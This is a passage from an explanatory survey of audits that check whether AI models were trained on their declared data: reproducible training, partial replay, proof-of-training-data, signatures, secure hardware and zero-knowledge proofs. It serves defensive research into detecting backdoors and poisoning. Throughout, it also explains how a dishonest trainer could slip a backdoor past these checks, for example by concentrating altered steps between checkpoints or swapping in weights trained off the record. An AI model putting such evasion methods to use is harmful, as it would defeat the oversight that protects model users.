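The main drawback is the size of the log. Even after compression, it took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 made 100 passes through a small set of images, or about 78,000 steps, which implies a log of more than 7 terabytes. The auditor used almost none of it, since only about 20 to 25 entries per step changed anything, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. Every large language model also has to be trained across many machines, which Srivastava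 and colleagues leave to future work.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can work out where the auditor will follow the log, and choose the rounding directions there. With n such places there are 2ⁿ possible models, and the trainer could keep whichever they like best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is limited because the trainer can choose so few roundings. But 25 per step adds up to about two million over a full run, so the number of possible models is enormous, although the trainer could only try a few of them. Their stronger argument is that all of these models come from the declared data and settings, and differ from each other less than models trained on the same data in a different order. A trainer is therefore unlikely to be able to build a chosen backdoor this way, but nobody has tested this thoroughly.

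### Giving every operation a fixed order

OPEN-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, removes the differences instead of recording them. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and mathematics. Gensyn aimed to let anyone repeat any step of the run on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits as the original cluster.

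Gensyn wrote an arithmetic library called RepOps, which performs every sum in the same order on every chip. Where chips behave differently, RepOps usually matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs turn the tiniest numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides the work. Most of the large matrix multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, which also helps because adding them involves no rounding.

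The training text is one numbered sequence of passages, each 4,097 tokens long. The seed and the list of data files fully determine this sequence, including which source supplies each document and the order of documents within each source. The GPUs take passages in turn, by number. If a machine fails and the run continues on fewer GPUs, the passages go to different GPUs but stay in the same sequence.

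The last part is communication between GPUs. After working through its passages, each GPU has its own estimate of how the weights should change, and the cluster has to average these estimates. The eight GPUs in a server (a node) first exchange their results and add them in order of GPU number. The nodes then combine their totals in pairs, combine the resulting totals in pairs, and so on, always with the same pairings.

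To replay a step, the auditor's program does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, which for most of the run means 288 small batches per step. The program adds up the results in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights and compares their fingerprint with the one Gensyn published for that step. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Gensyn published a fingerprint for every step but a full checkpoint only for every hundredth, so to check a step in between, an auditor would presumably have to replay the run from the previous checkpoint.

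At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured on an H100 GPU, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay all 80,957. They therefore suggest that many auditors each replay a few steps. If the auditors together cover every step and all the fingerprints match, they have checked the whole run.

### What reproducibility cost

The run used six nodes with eight H100s each and took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training. Donaghy and colleagues compared its speed with that of the same model in PyTorch, the standard training software, sped up by PyTorch's compiler.

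| Training software | Tokens per second, one node | Tokens per second, six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without fingerprints | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a fingerprint at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Without fingerprints, OPEN-1B's 8-bit training was 6.8 times slower than compiled PyTorch on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about a factor of five, which is a favourable count because part of the lost speed was recovered by switching to 8-bit numbers, which ordinary training could also use. When both used 16-bit numbers, RepOps was about 12 times slower on one node and 9 times slower on six. The fingerprints added about 6 seconds to every step, or a fifth of the total time on six nodes. With them, the run was nearly seven times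 slower than PyTorch, which could have processed the same text on the same machines in about four days.

The gap is smaller on six nodes partly because the slow network between them delayed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a cluster with a faster network, the gap might be closer to the one-node figure. Most of the fingerprinting overhead, however, should be avoidable. Gensyn calculated the fingerprints on the servers' CPUs, which meant copying the model's state out of the GPUs at every step, and it plans to use the GPUs instead.

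The 8-bit numbers also made the model slightly worse. By the end of training, its prediction error was about 0.2 nats higher than in a 16-bit comparison run. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as much text. Because of that extra text, most of the difference in scores may have nothing to do with reproducibility.

A fivefold slowdown would be prohibitive for a developer training a frontier model, but repeatability on the developer's own hardware appears to slow training much less. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic software for pretraining, later training and everyday use of the model, with minimal loss of speed. This is the company's own claim, and its stated aim is for the stages of its own pipeline to agree with each other, which is a weaker goal than getting the same bits on different chips. Still, it suggests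 that at least one large developer already considers deterministic training worthwhile, if only because it makes faults easier to track down.

### How far outsiders have checked OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit can now detect backdoors inserted through undisclosed data. They base this claim on the design and did not test it by inserting a backdoor and asking an auditor to find it. The argument is convincing for undeclared changes, since an extra document would almost certainly change the weights and therefore the fingerprint. A test could still reveal mistakes in the audit software that let an altered step go undetected.

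Declared poison poses the same problem for OPEN-1B as for any other model with public data. Its text comes from four existing collections. Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering that their creators had done and added only three simple filters, none of them designed to detect poison. Having all 332 million documents does not tell an auditor what is in them, although Donaghy and colleagues claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

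Donaghy and colleagues provide an application for outside auditors but do not report how many steps outsiders have replayed, and no such count seems to be public. Their strongest evidence that the real run repeats comes from steps they had to rerun. Engineering problems split the training into seven stretches, each starting from an earlier checkpoint, and the team compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. They made these comparisons on Gensyn's own cluster, so the results provide little evidence about other hardware.

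Gensyn has a commercial interest in the result, so it matters who does the checking. The company is building a computing network for machine learning that includes verifying other people's work, and Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. An auditor who uses Gensyn's library to check Gensyn's model depends on one supplier for both, and as with any shared library, the same backdoor could affect both the model and the check. Because RepOps fixes the order of operations, this dependence can be avoided if Gensyn documents that order fully enough for somebody else to write a second library that follows it, which should produce the same bits.

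### Verde and Hawkeye

RepOps first appeared in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, most of them from Gensyn), which describes a system for settling disputes between companies that train models for hire. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power has to decide who is right. The trainers compare fingerprints of their checkpoints to find where they diverge, then rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until they have found the exact step. Next, they compare fingerprints of the numbers entering and leaving each operation within that step. The referee only has to repeat the first operation on which they disagree, such as part of one matrix multiplication. This can take a few dozen megabytes of memory, while the full model would need many gigabytes.

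This guarantees the right result as long as at least one trainer is honest, but the client has to pay for the training at least twice. Reproducible arithmetic also added 67% to the training time of a Llama model with about a billion parameters on an A100 GPU, and 374% on the older and smaller T4. The A100 slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's, but Arun and colleagues used a single GPU and 32-bit numbers throughout. OPEN-1B's slowdown is relative to compiled 16-bit training, which is closer to what developers actually use.

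Badash and colleagues leave all the extra work to the auditor. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs at full speed, and the auditor uses software that imitates the rounding of the developer's GPU on an ordinary processor. To build this software, they fed carefully chosen numbers into the matrix units of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and worked out the order of addition, the precision and the rounding rules from the results. The software exactly reproduced the results of 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

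The method is far too slow to replay a language model's training. One multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on a recent Apple processor. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in a single step of OPEN-1B would take several months. Badash and colleagues think a slow check is acceptable because an auditor needs to do it only once, and they suggest a version for GPUs could be much faster. They have not yet imitated other parts of a model, such as the attention mechanism, which relates words to each other, or training across many machines. For now, the method is better suited to checking a single disputed operation, the kind Verde's referee has to settle.

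### Reinforcement learning

OPEN-1B covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes part of its own training data. The software that generates its answers handles many requests at once and uses different calculation routines depending on the number of requests. The results can differ in the last digit, which can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked. The rest of the answer then differs too, and the model learns from a different text.

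Developers have a reason to fix this even without audits. Most use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same words, which can make the training unstable. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes routines that add numbers in a fixed, tree-shaped order, so both programs get identical results even when they divide the model among GPUs differently.

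The slowdown from making results repeatable has shrunk quickly. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast routines already give the same result whatever other requests they are handling. Results vary because the software switches between routines, so they fixed the few values that determine the choice. With the same seeds, models of up to 70 billion parameters then generated the same answers bit for bit, even alongside different requests. The training program also computed exactly the same probabilities as the generating program. Generation took only 3% longer per token than with standard settings. In one comparison, training stayed stable with the new method and collapsed without it.

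These results cover repeating a run under changing workloads, and they don't establish that an auditor with different chips would get the same answers. Such an auditor could still take the recorded answers and scores as given and replay only the weight updates. That would show that training on those answers produced the released model, but not that the model wrote them. To check that, someone has to regenerate at least a sample of the answers from the checkpoints that supposedly produced them. Otherwise an insider could add poisoned answers to the record and pass them off as the model's own.

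## Checking a run by replaying part of it

A complete replay takes at least as much computing power as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that replayed every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore designed audits that replay only a small part of a run. The developer doesn't know in advance which part the auditor will choose, so a false entry anywhere in the record has some chance of being discovered.

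### The basic protocol

The designs differ in detail, but most of them follow the same steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the code, the settings and the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Some designs also record every single step, with fingerprints of the batch of data and of the training state before and after.
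3. After the last step, the developer seals the record by publishing one fingerprint that covers all of it.
4. Only then does anyone draw the random numbers that decide which steps to check.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before it and replays the training from there.
6. The auditor compares the result with the record.

Developers must seal the training record before the steps to replay are drawn at random, because a developer who already knew the chosen steps could repair them. *ReplayAudit*, a November 2026 design for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model, proposes taking the random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes new ones at fixed times. Developers must also be prevented from preparing several sealed records and submitting the one that gets the draw that suits them best.

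The seal has to cover everything that affects a step. *ReplayAudit* tested this on a tiny model by leaving items out of the sealed record one at a time. Without the fingerprint of the settings and base model, a cheat could swap the base model unnoticed. Leaving out the fingerprint of each batch let the cheat train on data outside the declared dataset.

Each replay starts from a checkpoint that the developer supplied. If the result matches, the auditor knows that this segment of training is genuine, but not whether the starting checkpoint is genuine. A false segment earlier in the run stays hidden unless the auditor's random selection includes it. The auditor also needs the data and checkpoints for the chosen steps, which many developers treat as trade secrets.

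### From proof of ownership to proof of training data

The approach goes back to proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. Someone who claims to have trained the model hands over the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints, starting where the weights changed most. A thief who copied only the finished weights would have to fabricate these records, which was supposed to take more work than honest training.

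The verifier doesn't expect an exact match, because different hardware rounds differently. Suppose the record contains a checkpoint W₀ and the next one, W₁, and the verifier trains from W₀ and arrives at V. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the error is

‖V − W₁‖ / ½(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where the double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The top line is the gap between the two results, and the bottom line is the average distance that the weights travelled from W₀. An error of 0.1 therefore means that the gap is a tenth of the distance travelled. The verifier accepts the stretch if the error is below a chosen limit. Later research showed that the original scheme could be made to accept false records.

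Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to enforcing rules on AI development. He proposed that the specialised chips used for large training runs should occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each copy. Unlike an audit of declared runs, this could also expose runs that the developer never declared. Shavit described what a check of the training record would have to achieve but left the method to others.

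Choi and colleagues took up that problem under the name Proof-of-Training-Data, with a stricter standard than proof-of-learning. A thief has no reason to use more computing power to forge a record than honest training would take, but a developer hiding something in a valuable model might, so the protocol should withstand anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. It has to establish that training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next, and that the developer could not have found a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved either point, but they offer a set of tests and invite others to break them.

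### Tying the random seed to the data

A developer who has secretly trained on poisoned data might look for a clean dataset that leads to the same model. Earlier attacks on proof-of-learning suggest two ways. The developer can choose starting weights close to the finished model and present them as random, so that hardly any training is necessary. Or the developer can construct training examples, or reorder existing ones, so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction.

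Both tricks require control over the starting weights or the order of the data. Choi and colleagues remove most of that control by calculating the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, and can change it to train on the same data again with a different seed. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order in which the model reads the documents.

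If the developer changes one letter in one document, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the order of the documents. This makes it very hard to tailor a document to the state of the model at a particular step, because editing the document also changes that state and moves the document elsewhere in the run. An auditor who has the dataset, or only the fingerprints of its documents, can recalculate the seed and check that the developer used it.

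The developer still has some freedom, since a 32-bit seed has about four billion possible values. Choi and colleagues argue that trial and error is the only way to find a useful one. They also argue that random starting weights are extremely unlikely to lead to one particular finished model, but this argument is an informal sketch that depends on assumptions about how neural networks train. The method needs the data to exist before training starts, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. If the data arrive in large portions, the developer can calculate a new seed for each portion.

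The seed commitment does not guard against poisoned documents in the declared data. The seed will still be valid if some of the documents d₁ to dₐ are poisoned.

### A test based on temporary overfitting

Repeating a stretch of training is too expensive to do for the whole run, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that an auditor could apply to every stretch. They used the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a document d and a set of weights W, they define

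M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. A high M means that the model predicts document d better than comparable text it was not trained on. In an honest run, M jumps between the last checkpoint before the model is trained on d and the first checkpoint after, then gradually declines. An auditor can sample the documents recorded for each stretch of training and check that M jumps during that stretch.

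Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and on three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Sampling 1% of the documents was usually enough to see the effect. The effect was clearer in larger models and faded towards the end of training in the smallest model. With this sample, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

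The test detected several kinds of forgery. When the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the model had not memorized the text from before the join. Fake checkpoints made by averaging the weights of two real ones showed no extra memorization of the text they had supposedly been trained on.

The same measurement can also reveal text that a developer listed but did not train on. Omitted documents behave like held-out text, so more of them than usual show little or no jump in M. The auditor estimates an upper limit on the share of text left out by dividing the proportion of documents with little or no jump in the recorded stretch by the proportion in the held-out text. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished honestly reported stretches from ones with only 5% of the text left out.

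But someone who hides poison usually adds text, and the overfitting test cannot detect added text, no matter how much there is. The auditor can measure M only for documents in the record, which leaves out the secret ones. In one experiment, the researchers added 50% more text to a stretch, and the test showed no difference.

Repeating the training revealed added text in two experiments by Choi and colleagues. They added 5% of text from the code-sharing site GitHub to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, and about 3% of ordinary text to a stretch of the smallest Pythia run. In both cases, the repeated training ended measurably further from the reported weights than it did when no text had been added. But 5% of a GPT-2 stretch is about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues'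 experiments don't establish how much smaller an addition could be and still be distinguished from rounding noise.

The auditor also has to know which stretches of training to repeat. A large addition of undeclared text makes the weights move further than in neighbouring stretches, which gives the auditor a reason to repeat that stretch. A developer could hide this by removing as much declared text as it secretly adds, although the test for missing text might then detect the removal. A modest addition to a few stretches would escape both checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights, and Donaghy and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason for making OPEN-1B reproducible bit for bit.

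### Checking the last layers after each step

An audit at the end of a run may find a problem only after the developer has spent months training a compromised model. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking during training instead. Its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, is meant for cases such as a supervisor checking an employee's work.

The trainer and auditor start from the same weights. The trainer performs one step, then hands over the new weights and the batch of data that supposedly produced them. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. Training calculates corrections backwards, starting from this layer, so the auditor can stop there and skip most of the work. The correction to the last layer still depends on the whole batch, so secret examples will alter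 it. The auditor rejects the step if its version of the layer differs from the trainer's by more than a set limit, which is based on repeated honest runs.

Seddik and colleagues tested partial replay while fine-tuning four small models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The trainer claimed to have used clean data, but 10% to 75% of the examples in the batch were poisoned. Some of the poison taught the model to refuse harmless requests after a trigger, and the rest taught it to comply with harmful ones.

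When 10% of the batch was poisoned, the last layer of three models differed from the auditor's version clearly more than it did in an honest run. For Llama 3.2 1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, unless the auditor checked a few more layers. In the best case, a check took a third as long as a training step. Hiding extra steps made the trainer easier to catch, and hiding three more than tripled the difference.

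These results provide little evidence about well-hidden backdoors. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, but they also refused 15% to 46% of those without it, which ordinary testing would reveal. With 10% poisoned, the second backdoor hardly worked, and the models complied with harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it. Seddik and colleagues report distances between weights, but not how often an auditor would catch a cheating trainer or accuse an honest one.

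The poisoned share is also much higher than an attacker needs. The fine-tuning batches held only about 16,000 tokens, so a dozen or so short examples made up 10%. Pretraining batches are far larger, and one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would make up a share of an OPEN-1B training step about 280 times smaller than the lowest share in these tests. Nobody has shown that such a small change could be distinguished from noise in the last layer. An exact comparison would solve this problem and might be possible, since the protocol already assumes that trainer and auditor use identical hardware, but Seddik and colleagues did not test one.

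Checking only the last layers creates another weakness. A trainer could tamper directly with an earlier layer and compute the last ones correctly. The auditor would accept the step, and both sides would continue from the altered weights.

### An audit of a 7-billion-parameter model

*ReplayAudit* avoids the problem of small differences by requiring an exact match, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the company that trained the model. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

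The main new idea is to use the record to decide which steps to check. For each step, the company reports the loss and the size of the change to the weights. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are, draws about 80% of the sample from the most unusual 15% of steps, and draws the rest at random from the remaining steps. The company could have made the figures up, so the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to replay, and rejects a run only if the replay contradicts the record.

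The researchers tested the complete system on a 100-step run of Qwen2.5-7B, with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three violations: a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the weight change at step 35, and an update at step 51 that never took place. The random draw selected ten steps, including 35 and 51. The auditor's program accepted the first seven, then stopped at step 35, where the recorded weight change was zero but the replayed change was about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations also found them.

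This audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It took that long because the program had to replay 34 steps to check eight, including every step between a checkpoint and the step being checked. The audit sampled steps only once, from one run, so it shows that the system works but not how often it would catch a cheat. None of the planted violations was a backdoor. The closest test used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the auditor rejected a run in which the company had swapped a batch of data.

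Choosing unusual steps helps detect only some violations. When the researchers secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five of 100 steps, the auditor needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of drawing an altered step, compared with 37 under plain random sampling, and a complete audit took 49% less time. With ten altered steps, the auditor needed 6 checks instead of 20, and the audit took 67% less time. When the company skipped five updates instead, none of them ranked among the most unusual steps, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling.

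In each case the researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest company could also report inconspicuous figures for the altered steps. The researchers calculated that an auditor relying on those figures would then need 92 checks in a 200-step run with five violations, compared with 74 under plain random sampling. Even if the figures are honest, a few poisoned documents in a large batch might not affect the loss or the weight change much, which is another reason to use plain random sampling when looking for backdoors.

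The evidence for exact replay is stronger. The researchers replayed 900 steps each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 steps for Qwen2.5-14B, and all 2,100 matched in every bit. The slowdown for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 13.4% with 512-token training passages to 49.9% with 2,048-token passages. Deterministic arithmetic caused almost all of it. Taking the fingerprints and saving the records added less than 1%, so a developer who already trains deterministically could seal its record with almost no further slowdown.

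*ReplayAudit* also reports a control with declared poison, which the audit detected in 0% of cases. This control only simulated the sampling and did not involve training a poisoned model. For each type of attack, the simulation marked certain steps as invalid and counted how often a random draw would lead to one of them. Declared poison doesn't make any step invalid, so the result had to be zero. The control illustrates the principle that an honest replay reproduces declared poison, but it is not independent evidence for it.

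### How many steps to draw

The chance of catching an undeclared change depends mainly on how many steps it affects. Suppose that a run has N steps, k of them are false, and the auditor checks s steps chosen at random. Let C(n, m) stand for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. There are C(N, s) possible samples, and C(N − k, s) of them contain no false step. The chance of drawing at least one false step is therefore

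P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

The table uses the example in *ReplayAudit*, a run of 200 steps. Its last column applies a simple model of deterrence, in which a cheater gains something if the audit misses the cheating and incurs a penalty if the audit catches it. The cheater loses on average if the penalty is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the probability of being caught.

| False steps | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Penalty that deters cheating, with 10 checks |
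|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 | More than 19 times the gain |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 | More than 3.4 times the gain |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 | More than 1.45 times the gain |

Random checks work well against a company that skips a large part of the training to save money, because it has to cheat at many steps to save much. They work poorly against someone who needs to cheat only once. The deterrence model also assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty and that the cheater weighs it against the gain as a business would, which an intelligence service planting a backdoor might not do.

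The auditor's chances are somewhat better than those in the table, because replaying from a checkpoint also checks the steps between the checkpoint and the target. The researchers calculated that with a checkpoint every five steps, ten checks and five false steps, the chance of covering a false step rises from 23% to 55%. This requires a longer replay.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic shows how well a partial replay would protect a pretraining run like OPEN-1B. If its developer had secretly added 250 poisoned documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, the documents would together take up only about 9% of a 4.7-million-token step, so they would all fit into one step.

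The run had 80,957 steps. An auditor who replays 1% of them, about 810 steps chosen at random, has a 1% chance of finding a single altered one. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to replay 90% of the run. If the developer spreads the documents over more steps, the odds improve quickly:

| Altered steps | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
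| 250, with one document in each | 92% |

These figures assume that the auditor can check each step separately and that any alteration produces a mismatch, as it should with bitwise reproducible training. But the auditor would probably replay whole stretches, because the published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. Replaying 1% of the run then means choosing eight of about 810 stretches. A developer who knew this could put all the altered steps, even dozens of them, between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the auditor would have about a 1% chance of discovering them.

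The example only illustrates coverage and does not show that one step is enough to install a backdoor. Some evidence suggests that it isn't. In experiments with Pythia, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model needs several updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, but they have not tested this directly.

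A developer willing to tamper with the weights can avoid this limitation. They could train the backdoor into a copy of the model off the record, for as many steps as needed, and then swap in the copy's weights between two recorded steps. The record would contain only one false step, and a random sample of 1% of the steps would again have a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would probably notice a large jump in the weights. But Choi and colleagues warn that small edits can also carry backdoors, and a step that hides one might look like any other until somebody replays it.

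## Hashes, signatures and proofs for training that stays secret

Even a partial replay requires data, code and checkpoints that most developers of large models keep secret. A regulator could inspect everything in confidence and replay some of the run, but only if the developer agrees or is required to give it access. Everyone else has to rely on tools that support particular claims about the training without revealing the rest. The simplest tool is a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, and the most powerful is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it did a computation correctly without disclosing the inputs.

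### Manifests and expired web addresses

A dataset manifest lists every file in a dataset with its fingerprint, so anyone with a copy can see which files have changed since the maintainer made the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed why this matters in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They studied large collections of captioned images that maintainers distributed as lists of web addresses. This avoids copying other people's pictures, but each developer then downloads whatever is at each address that day. Some addresses used expired domain names. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images.

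A fingerprint next to each address stops this attack, because a substituted image won't match it. It doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the maintainer computed the fingerprint. For example, if someone poisons a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the snapshot will include the poisoned text and still match its fingerprint.

Fingerprint checks also reject files with harmless changes. If a website shrinks or recompresses its pictures, they look the same but their fingerprints change, and a developer who enforces the manifest must discard them all. A looser fingerprint could ignore such changes, but it could also let small malicious ones through, as a tolerance can when training is replayed.

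Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and recommended defences. Img2dataset, a common tool for downloading such collections, now has an option to check each image against a listed fingerprint. Maintainers can also avoid the problem by distributing the content itself, as Ai2 does with the text for its OLMo models.

A developer with a secret dataset can keep the manifest private and publish a single hash of it. This makes later changes to the manifest detectable but, like any hash commitment, doesn't show that the developer trained only on the listed files.

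### Signed models

Someone who replaces a model on a download site can often replace the fingerprint beside it too. To prevent this, the publisher can add a digital signature by signing the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, offers this option, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found that fewer than 2% of models use it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, suggests that looking after keys puts publishers off because it is laborious and prone to accidents.

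Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore adapted Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software in which nobody has to keep a key:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key. It typically expires after about ten minutes.
3. The publisher signs the model's fingerprint with this key and no longer needs it.
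4. Sigstore adds the details to a public log from which nobody can delete entries.

The log lets the real publisher notice an entry they didn't make, though it can't stop someone with a stolen login from signing a tampered model. It also lets users check that they have the same version as everyone else, which makes it harder to send one victim a different copy. Signing the 2.3 terabytes of files for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing fingerprints. Signing the 8-billion-parameter version took a second and a half.

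A signature rules out changes between publication and download, such as a hosting site swapping the weights, but not problems introduced earlier. A developer can sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend also signing a provenance document, which records what went into a model and how the developer made it. The signed document is more useful to an investigator than a signed file of weights, and nobody can change it later without detection. But the signature only establishes who made the claims, and the signer may be lying or mistaken.

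### Proving that a document was or wasn't in the data

Suppose an investigator finds a poisoned document on the web and wants to know whether a developer trained on it. The developer can answer without disclosing its dataset if it has published the root hash of a hash tree built from its training documents.

To prove that the document is in the dataset, the developer reveals the fingerprints beside its path up the tree. The investigator combines them with the document's own fingerprint, level by level, and checks that the result matches the published fingerprint. For a dataset of 100 million documents, the developer needs to reveal only about 27 fingerprints.

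The developer can also prove that a document is absent, because each document's content determines its place in the tree. The developer opens the branch where the document would be and shows that it holds something else or nothing. In a simple tree, this would reveal information about neighbouring documents. Meiklejohn and colleagues prevent this by calculating each position with a secret key, while still letting the developer prove that the position is right. They also disguise the fingerprints with random numbers. With existing software, building a tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

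These proofs prevent a developer from changing its answer later, but they have two serious weaknesses in a search for poison. The investigator has to know which document to ask about, and the proofs only work for exact copies. If the attacker published many versions of a document, each with a few words changed, the developer can truthfully prove that the investigator's version is absent while others remain in the data.

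A dishonest developer could also build the tree from a clean dataset and train on a different one. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only once someone has established that the tree matches the training data. Besides having a trusted inspector replay the training, the main ways to establish this are secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Secure hardware

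*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept by the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers that can store secret keys and sign statements about the machine.

When the server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of its firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and critical system files, so tampering with any of them changes the recorded values. The system then adds fingerprints of the training code, the settings and the data, and finally of the trained weights. A signed certificate links the weights to the declared inputs, and a verifier can check it without repeating the training. If the hardware and the recorded software work as intended, a valid certificate rules out undeclared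 data, altered training code and later edits to the weights.

AICert covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it did not demonstrate an audit of secret data. No outsider had audited it, and its robustness was untested. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they also say that the project has not yet addressed poisoned datasets. The claim about backdoors is too strong, because AICert would also certify a run on poisoned data.

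The verifier also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. If the manufacturer leaked its signing keys or was forced to hand them over, whoever obtained them could forge certificates. AICert used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider, Microsoft, runs as software, so the verifier had to trust Microsoft as well. Fingerprints taken at startup identify the software that was loaded, but they don't rule out a later break-in through a flaw in that software.

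These problems are more serious when governments want to check each other's developers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object that a handful of companies control the necessary chips. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years, and propose relying mainly on proofs instead.

### What a proof of one training step establishes

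A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in a chip maker with trust in mathematics and in the software that checks the proof. For one training step, the developer publishes the dataset's fingerprint c, the fingerprints h and h′ of the weights before and after the step, and the learning rate η. It then proves that there are weights W and W′ and a batch of documents B for which all of the following hold:

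- W has the fingerprint h, and W′ has the fingerprint h′.
- Every document in B belongs to the dataset with the fingerprint c.
- W′ = W − η∇L(W, B)

The last line is the training rule. L is the model's error on the batch, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way. Real systems use a more elaborate rule, so the proof must also cover the optimizer's running averages. The auditor learns that suitable weights and documents exist but doesn't see them.

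To produce the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a very long list of equations, and the developer proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Since the fingerprint after one step is also the fingerprint before the next, the developer can link the proofs into a chain. It can also merge two proofs into one that covers both steps, and repeat this until a single short proof covers the whole run.

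If the chain covers every step exactly, it rules out the same undeclared data, settings and weight edits as a complete bit-for-bit replay, but the auditor doesn't need the data or a GPU cluster. The developer, however, has to do a great deal of extra computation.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

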